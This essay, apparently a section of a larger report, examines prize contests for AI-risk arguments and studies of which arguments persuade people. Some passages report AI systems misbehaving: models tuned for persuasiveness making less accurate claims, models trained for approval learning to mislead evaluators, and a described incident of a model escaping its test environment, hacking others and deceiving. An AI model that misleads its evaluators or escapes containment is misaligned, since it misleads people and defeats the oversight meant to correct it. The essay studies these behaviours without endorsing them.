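The most direct evidence that persuasiveness and accuracy can conflict comes from AI chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The researchers studied what makes such models persuasive. Further training after a model's initial training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the model's instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. These are relative increases, so a model that normally moved opinion by 8 points would move it by about 12 after a 51% increase. The methods worked by getting the models to find and use information quickly and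 strategically. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

This resembles what John feared, since some of the models had been trained specifically to persuade. But it does not show that the false claims made them persuasive. A model that includes more facts in a conversation may be more convincing because it seems well informed, and may make more mistakes because it makes more difficult claims. In that case, someone could remove the errors and keep much of the effect.

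The result transfers only partly to human contests. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations in which a model could keep producing information, while a one-liner has room for at most one factual claim, and many have none. Entrants in 2022 also had to give sources, and staff checked the facts. The study measured accuracy rather than soundness, and an argument can be unsound even if all its claims are accurate. It therefore gives some reason to expect persuasiveness and soundness to be negatively correlated, but it does not provide a value to use in the model above.

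The warning applies better to long explainers, which often persuade by presenting a lot of information. It also applies to any entrant who asks a chatbot to make a draft more convincing, because changing a model's instructions was one of the methods that made models more persuasive but less accurate.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories talk to a language model that tried to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. Persuasion can therefore be accurate, at least when the facts are on the persuader's side. But historians and engineers have already investigated most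 of the events that conspiracy theories are about, which gave the model an advantage that advocates of x-risk lack.

False claims can also spread more widely than true ones. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, studied about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted. The false stories also tended to be more novel. The study measured sharing rather than belief. It also covered only stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated, so the gap may be different for ordinary posts. But the finding is still relevant to contests that judge entries by how widely they could spread, as the Future of Life Institute's did in 2024.

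The judges' weaknesses may matter as much as the audience's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied models that were trained to earn people's approval but not told to deceive anyone. Evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

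Those evaluators were judging answers to reading questions and programming problems, which have known right answers. Contest judges have no such answers to compare with for most claims about future AI. Human entrants also get far less practice than a model in training, which receives feedback on thousands of attempts. The entrants in 2022 mostly learned the result once, after the contest ended. A contest that ran every year and published its winners would give entrants more chances to learn what its judges fail to notice.

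## Contest rules meant to reward truth

Two commenters on the 2022 competition suggested ways to make it less of a contest in persuasion. John suggested paying for fast, memorable explanations instead. Jacob suggested giving half the money to compelling arguments against worrying about AI. This would have made the prize two-sided, meaning open to arguments for opposing conclusions, rather than one-sided. Jacob thought one such argument might be that more capable models will help people think about these problems later, making work done now less valuable.

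One commenter first found this reasonable, then decided it was a really bad idea. They thought paying people to find flaws in an argument was useful, but paying for polished rhetoric against your own position might cancel out whatever the contest achieved. Someone replied that the two sides would cancel out only if both were equally easy to argue for, and hoped that the true one would attract better arguments.

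Who is right probably depends on the format. At the earlier rates of 5% for a true claim and 1% for a false one, 400 entries on each side would produce about 20 compelling arguments for the true conclusion and four for the false one. An organiser who pays for both sides therefore loses little if they are right about x-risk, and might find out if they are wrong. With one-liners the two rates may be nearly equal, in which case the contest would produce about as many compelling slogans for the false conclusion as for the true one.

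Another commenter preferred to pay for refutations of the posted arguments, since the goal was truth rather than fairness to both sides. This avoids most of the objection, because refuting one bad argument for x-risk doesn't weaken the good ones. Hough was open to accepting arguments on either side and promised to discuss it with the other organisers, but the contest stayed one-sided.

### The Future Fund's worldview prize

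In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which had paid for the short-argument competition, tried something closer to Jacob's idea by offering between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views about AI. The worry about cancelling out did not apply, because the audience was the fund itself. Its estimates affected how it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and it admitted that its whole interest in AI might be misguided.

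| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

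The estimates came from Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, and his colleagues did not necessarily share them. People who agreed with him could still win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on one of the questions. The fund offered the same sum for the best critique of its position, and promised to award at least six prizes even if nobody reached a threshold.

By the fund's own estimate, entrants arguing for less risk had a better chance of winning $500,000 than those arguing for more. If Beckstead's 15% was well calibrated, new arguments should leave it at 15% on average. Suppose they eventually move it to either 7% or 35%. The chance *x* of ending at 7% must then satisfy 7*x* + 35(1 − *x*) = 15, so *x* is about 71%. Entrants who thought 15% was far too low would have expected the opposite.

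More seriously, a commenter noticed that thresholds can reward entrants for withholding arguments. An entrant might have one argument that would lower the estimate from 15% to 7% and another that would bring it back up to 12%. Publishing only the first would win $500,000, while publishing both would miss the threshold. The commenter suggested paying in proportion to the size of each shift, so that entrants could earn something for both arguments. Another commenter replied that small shifts are worth less than they seem. An estimate that moves a tenth as far redirects about a tenth as much money and improves the use of each redirected dollar by about a tenth as much, so the benefit is only about a hundredth as large. That is a fair defence of thresholds, but they still reward withholding arguments, even in a contest that either side can win.

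Beckstead conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment. If the superforecasters thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the large prizes, that entrant would receive at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved their skill only on shorter-term questions.

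Many potential entrants still did not know what to write. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, told the Future Fund that he had started writing an argument that existential risk is high but could not tell whether it addressed Beckstead's real uncertainties. A commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the fund had not already changed its views after expert reviewers criticized the research it relied on. The forecaster Nuño Sempere said he would rather read the reasons behind a writer's estimate than the reasons the writer expects to convince others. His complaint applies to any prize for changing minds, including one that rewards arguments on both sides.

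FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline of 23 December. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote in a personal capacity that payment now seemed very unlikely. About three weeks before the launch, Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, had warned that entrants risk doing good work and then not getting the evaluation they expected. Losing the sponsor is an extreme version of this. Wildeford also noted that many people cannot afford months of unpaid work for an uncertain reward, and that sponsors often think they have explained what they want when they have not. Wildeford suggested remedies including start-up money, smaller prizes for milestones, and more time spent working out the criteria before the launch.

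### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later that November, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) announced that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, would take up the Future Fund's idea. Entrants could submit work they had published since the Future Fund's launch, but the top prize was now $50,000.

Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the thresholds. Entrants chose one of two questions, on the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges based 67% of their decision on how far an essay changed their beliefs and 33% on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. They considered every good-faith entry. The Future Fund had not planned to read everything, and one of its critics had noted that half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy prize had received almost no attention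 on the EA Forum.

The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, roughly the opposite of what Habryka had wanted. Revealing what the judges doubt makes the essays more relevant, but it also shows entrants which doubts to exploit. Open Philanthropy did publish the range of the panel's estimates for the probability of a catastrophe, which ran from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that argued convincingly for 20% would therefore have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others', and both changes would have counted in its favour.

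The contest received 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years ($50,000).
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind ($50,000).
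- David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% ($37,500).
- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of broadly comparable events ($37,500).
- Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably existentially safe ($25,000).
- Alex Bates argued that averaging forecasts in a different way makes the risk look smaller ($25,000).

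Schukraft described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, so people could win by contradicting the sponsor. The rules also let entrants win by arguing that the sponsor was too relaxed, but apparently nobody did. One reader praised a losing entry by Marius Hobbhahn, which argued that AGI would arrive sooner. The pattern did not surprise Schukraft, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their views. But an essay that put the risk at 90% would also have challenged a panel whose highest estimate was about 50%. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to a forecasting tournament for the same reason.

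The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They liked some essays for arguing clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected, and they accepted that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Schukraft said, when asked how much the essays had changed opinions, that they had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". This was a modest result for a contest that gave two-thirds of the weight to changing beliefs. Schukraft gave no figures for the judges' estimates before and after reading.

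Readers disagreed most about the essay on markets. It argued that investors who expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill them, would save less, so interest rates would rise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz still stood by the rebuttal he had published when the essay first appeared, and regretted not entering it in the contest. Matthew Barnett suggested that excitement about AI might lead people to invest more, which would push rates down. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay, arguing that investors have a lot of money at stake in being right. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to the judges and put weak essays on reading lists.

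The dispute about Bates's essay was more technical. If one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%. Stein-Perlman considered this the wrong statistic, while Jaime Sevilla replied that it has the better record in forecasting. Sevilla thought the real mistake was to treat forecasts for each stage of the argument as independent, because a forecaster who gives one stage a high probability may well do the same for the others. Readers made these points within two days of the announcement. The judges could have used them if the contest had included an open period for objections before the final decision.

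### What a change of mind measures

These contests still rewarded persuasion, because an essay that changes a judge's estimate has persuaded the judge. They differed from the competition for one-liners mainly in whom entrants had to persuade. Grantmakers who work on AI can spend an hour on a doubtful premise, look up the sources and ask a colleague. They also have a reason to be careful, because a false argument that convinces them may lead them to waste their organisation's money.

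Having several expert judges helps much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose each of five judges has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all learned the subject from the same reports and tend to overlook the same things, that chance could be close to 20%. Open Philanthropy wrote that its published work on AI broadly represented its panel's views, so some overlap was likely. However, the judges came from two teams, and their estimates varied widely.

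The philosopher David Thorstad asked the Future Fund for some judges who were less worried about AI. In a similar discussion about Open Philanthropy, someone objected that a funder gains nothing if an outsider votes for an argument that the funder finds unconvincing. That objection makes sense if the contest exists to inform the funder, but if it exists to find good arguments, the outsider may be the only judge who notices one.

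### Forecasts, bets and bounties

None of these judges could compare an essay with what eventually happened. A 2026 contest partly avoided this problem by separating predictions from advice. According to the Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the centre's forecasters first made predictions in five areas, including autonomous weapons, jobs and a possible AI market crash. Entrants then used one of the forecasts to write a short brief for a political leader. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the 29 submissions.

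The Swift Centre asked entrants to say where they disagreed with the forecast and to set out up to three options, which could include doing nothing. It published every submission and promised to send the best ones to people in government and policy, but did not mention a cash prize. The forecasts covered the following 18 to 24 months, so anyone can soon check their accuracy. The advice is harder to check. The contest's organiser described policy as predicting the future and then predicting how an intervention will change it, but nobody can see what would have happened without the intervention.

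The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, paid for criticism of *AI 2027*, its already published, detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The researchers wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. On its *About Us* page, the nonprofit offers $100 for each error a reader finds, at least $250 for changing the researchers' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also invites people who disagree to bet against it.

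A few weeks after *AI 2027* was published, an update from the AI Futures Project reported two confirmed bets and one alternative scenario, but did not mention any payments for errors. In one bet, Diego Basch wins $100 if AI has not reached *AI 2027*'s "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and loses $100 otherwise. Unlike a judge's decision, a bet rewards whoever turns out to be right. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so people can bet only on earlier steps in the argument.

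The update also showed how much outside critics can find. Peter Johnson objected that the scenario's timelines model assumed such rapid acceleration that it would predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The researchers admitted they had built this part quickly and roughly, but they still thought the trend was a real possibility and said they had relied more on a different model. Checking only quotations and dates would have missed the problem.

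### Four safeguards compared

The table compares four safeguards for a contest like the one in 2022. The costs are rough estimates for 80 finalists. They assume that fact-checking each entry takes an hour at $50 an hour and that, as before, 50 people are paid $1 each to assess it.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Falsehoods the judges recognise | Selective use of true claims, and errors the judges share | Little beyond the judging itself |
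| Fact-check | Wrong figures, dates and quotations | Bad reasoning and premises nobody can look up | $4,000 |
| Two-sided eligibility | Strong opposing arguments the sponsor would have left out | One-sidedness within each entry | Up to half the prize money |
| Audience test of understanding | Lines that impress people without teaching them anything | False ideas that people understand perfectly | $4,000 |

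An accuracy threshold costs the least, and any contest should have one, but how well it works depends on the judges who apply it. Fact-checking suits long explainers better than analogies. Two-sided eligibility suits a sponsor that wants to learn something. It appeals much less to one that has already decided what to tell the public, though such a sponsor could still pay for refutations.

A test of understanding comes closest to what John asked for, but if only people worried about x-risk write the answers, a listener can get full marks without knowing any of the objections. The organisers could ask a sceptic to write half the questions, so that entrants would do better by explaining the strongest objection as well. Including that objection would be hard in 25 words, so this test probably suits explainers better than one-liners.

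The Center for AI Safety could also have used the free public criticism it was already getting to check facts. It could have posted its 80 or so finalists for two weeks and paid readers $100 for each error they found. If a quarter of the finalists had contained one error each, this would have cost about $2,000, or a tenth of the prize money.

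## Experiments on which arguments change minds

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how persuasive the winning and losing entries in an AI-risk contest are. We can therefore only guess, from experiments on other texts, whether the judges picked the arguments that change minds. Some of these experiments suggest that people who already worry about AI are poor at predicting what will persuade people who don't.

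The experiments also measure different outcomes. People can enjoy a text without understanding it, understand it without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Most researchers measured only one or two of these responses, usually within minutes of people reading the text.

### Recent tests with the public

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers that 815 Americans gave before and after reading a packet of articles about AI. Of these, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet, with extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so the rest had probably understood the text.

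After reading, the Doomsday readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not, and the data on testing about 37 times. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about people losing control of AI, the belief closest to x-risk. A text can apparently make people dislike AI more without clearly convincing them of its argument. This part of the study also had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering questions about AI twice.

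The other 718 participants read neutral packets with randomly varied wording. Some read that nobody understands how AI models think and make decisions, while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. This is mildly discouraging for a one-liner contest, where entrants often compete to find better words for a familiar point. However, the packets were seven or eight pages long, and wording probably matters more when there are only 25 words.

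An experiment on conspiracy theories also suggests that content matters more than persuasive technique. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI system that discussed conspiracy beliefs with people under different instructions. When the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade people, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it tried to persuade them. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

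This supports John's 2022 suggestion that the organisers ask for fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion. Shorter conversations also worked about as well, but these were 588 words long, more than 20 times the limit for a one-liner. As in the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the AI also had the advantage of discussing well-investigated topics.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections and questions for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

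In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the surveys of 89 people who answered both before and after the event. The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only 35 people changed their answer, and 29 of them raised it. The paper's table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

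| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers changed their minds more over the evening than people who already knew the arguments. This could be because the arguments were good and the newcomers had not heard them, or because the arguments had flaws that experience helps people notice. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

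Newcomers also gained the most confidence, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This increase may not be justified, because they had spent only an hour on a question that experts disagree about, and the survey did not test participants' understanding.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt some pressure to raise their estimates. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group and no later survey. It is still closer than most of the others to how organisers intended their material to be used, because a real audience heard a real case for x-risk.

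### Extinction compared with other subjects

People choosing among several messages about AI risk tend not to choose those about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents repeatedly saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

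The researchers think this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because nothing in their own lives compares with an AI takeover. The experiment did not test either explanation. It also measured which message people thought would move them, and people can be wrong about that. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The best-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

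Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. A good contest entry on existential risk might have done better than the three messages here, but nobody entered one.

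Describing real incidents may make AI risk seem less remote. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July 2026 the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the consultants replaced the warnings with the story of what they called the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

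Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts and gave no figures for the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. The result is still plausible, and it favours the entrants who told accurate stories about programs that cheat.

The July groups supported all six policies that the consultants proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An organiser who measured only support for regulation would therefore learn little about whether an argument about existential risk had persuaded people. Someone may want AI companies to report incidents because they worry about privacy or jobs, and have no opinion on extinction.

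Few researchers have measured whether arguments lead people to act. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A signature takes little effort, but it is better evidence than a promise to sign. The experiment was about AI and jobs, so a similar test of arguments about existential risk would be useful.

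### Public tests from 2023 and 2024

The earlier tests reached a public that knew less about the subject. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts someone as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. In its first two surveys, 7% and then 12% of Americans counted as aware. The figure later reached 24%, and in its updated measurement it was 34%. The samples were small. The survey that found 24% had 300 people, so that figure could easily be off by five points, but the overall increase is much larger.

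In 2023 the organisation also tested news items and videos by surveying people before and after they saw one. After material from *The Economist*, typical concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The organisation suspected that trusted outlets have more influence, but the outlets had also published different things. It could have separated the effect of the outlet from that of the content by showing the same article under several outlets' names.

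Its awareness question is also a poor test of whether a particular film convinced anyone. Someone who has just watched a film about AI causing extinction will probably think of AI when asked to name a cause of extinction, even if they found the film ridiculous. The question is still good for measuring what the public has heard of.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked more directly about belief. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in a few steps and lists counterarguments. The first is the familiar argument about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the survey that followed, which covered around 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the risk of extinction or substantial disempowerment from AI, read one argument, rated how compelling it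 was, and estimated the risk again.

In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) from an initial 24%. Much of this movement may have been noise. People who answered with a slider both raised and lowered their estimates much more often than people who typed a number, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

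AI Impacts also included a control argument, presented as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, though its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their estimates. If the public finds an irrelevant argument about as compelling as real ones, then asking people which arguments they find compelling is a bad way to choose between them. Contest judges think harder than survey respondents, but they also rate how compelling an argument seems, and they know less about what newcomers believe.

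The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the comparison of AI with a second intelligent species, ranked lower. Many of the analogies in the 2022 competition, such as those involving ants, apes and gorillas, belong to this lower-ranked group. But with about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in another survey.

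The argument from expert opinion came last. One reader suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Half the respondents had started with estimates of 11% or higher, so the lower figure may have reassured them. Even an accurate one-liner about the typical AI researcher's estimate could have the same effect.

In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. At Harvard, however, Kestin raised objections for half an hour, and most of the people who changed their estimates still increased them. The results may differ mainly because Soares could reply to the objections. A reader of the AI Impacts survey proposed adding a response to each counterargument, which would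 fairly test whether an explainer can be honest about objections and still persuade.

The results also depend on how researchers ask about change. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 20% moved upwards for AI Impacts, but that meant giving a higher probability, which is a stricter standard than becoming "more concerned". Someone can be more concerned about a risk that they still consider very unlikely.

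These small effects make it expensive to rank contest entries by how much they change beliefs. Suppose people's estimates vary by about 10 points between the two questions for reasons unrelated to the argument. With 50 readers per entry, the standard error of the average change is 10/√50, or about 1.4 points, roughly the size of the effect that AI Impacts found. Reducing it to half a point would take 400 readers per entry. At $1 per reader, testing 80 finalists would cost $32,000, more than the 2022 prize fund. Testing only the judges' ten favourites would cost $4,000 and would at least show whether any worked much better or worse than the others.

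### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of x-risk campaigns often object that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's current harms, such as misinformation and bias. Hoes and Gilardi tested this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject rather than style.

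The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. People's ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment but not in the third, which had more participants.

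Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they were right to adjust their results and repeat the experiment. The study is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias. It cannot rule out that years of such headlines would take up politicians' time, which is more limited than survey respondents' capacity for worry.

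The researchers also admitted that their capability question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They asked about signing a petition as well, but their main published results are about beliefs.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, December 2022) is the closest thing to a check on the judges' taste. Gates and Burns had about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Each researcher rated every item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking. It also lists the session in which researchers saw each item, because the order may have affected their ratings.

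| Rank | Item | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 5 |
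| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 3 |

The bottom three were the ones that Gates and Burns thought were great and knew to be popular among effective altruists. The Center for AI Safety advertised for entrants in the same community, so its judges may well have shared some of these tastes. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field, and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

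But small differences in rank mean little. The average score for liking was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, and a reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. The researchers could also see who had written each item, so they may have been rating the authors' reputations. Gates, who wrote the second-placed item, was helping to run the survey, though participants seemed willing to criticise.

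A reader pointed out that some of the better-liked items were less insistent about x-risk. A researcher could enjoy Steinhardt's posts and agree with them without changing their opinion of x-risk, while Carlsmith's talk could have annoyed most of its audience and still changed a few minds. Gates and Burns did not ask about changes of belief, so we can't tell which item changed more minds.

Which item works best also depends on the audience. Cotra's essay includes a comparison with a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell the honest candidates from the flatterers. Wilson's explainer for the public used the same comparison and apparently did well, while Cotra's essay came seventh of eight among specialists.

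Hardly any of these studies followed people for long enough to see whether the effects last. Gates, a partial exception, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks in 2022. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result relies on people's own accounts of why they hold their beliefs, and a personal conversation is much harder to repeat than a written paragraph. Still, it compares well with anything researchers have shown for a short written message about existential risk.

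### Months of argument between forecasters

Other people argued for much longer and hardly changed their minds. In summer 2022, while the Center was judging its short arguments, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated threats to humanity for four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so entrants could not do well by persuasion alone.

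By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Few participants had changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, discussing them and looking for the questions on which they actually disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) treats the exercise as a test of the limits of such collaboration.

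The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, because the participants had received plenty of both.

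This suggests that a better paragraph is unlikely to convert a determined sceptic. But these 22 people had mostly formed their opinions already, and the institute had selected them because they disagreed. At Harvard too, people who knew the arguments well changed their views much less than newcomers did. Neither result rules out that a good explanation could persuade a congressional aide who has never thought about the subject.

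The two groups were also closer than their estimates for 2100 suggest. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause an outcome such as extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, so an entry that argues only that AI could one day overpower people would tell many of these sceptics something they already accept.

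The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what AI systems went on to do. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

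That does not make the experts right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate over all 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, including ones on other subjects.

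## What became of the winning material

The Center for AI Safety released the winning short arguments in August 2022, keeping the simplest of its promises. The table compares what the organisers promised that year with what followed. The last promise was about the explainer bounty.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Put the best entries in a public repository | The Center released a spreadsheet of about 80 |
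| Open a second contest, for longer work, in about a month | The explainer bounty opened about ten weeks later than planned |
| Test the arguments on all three audiences | The announcement of the results mentions no tests |
| Combine the best entries into executive summaries | The Center offered other people $2,000 each for explainers, including executive summaries |
| Use the arguments in outreach | The Center quoted part of a winning entry in its own announcement |
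| Publish the bounty's results in January 2023 | No published results can be found |

The results of the audience tests would have been the most useful to outsiders. ThomasW said in August that the organisers lacked the data to rank the top 80, which suggests that they had not run a large test by then. They may have run smaller ones, or tested the arguments later. They had promised only to collect feedback from the audiences, so the lack of published results does not show that they broke that promise.

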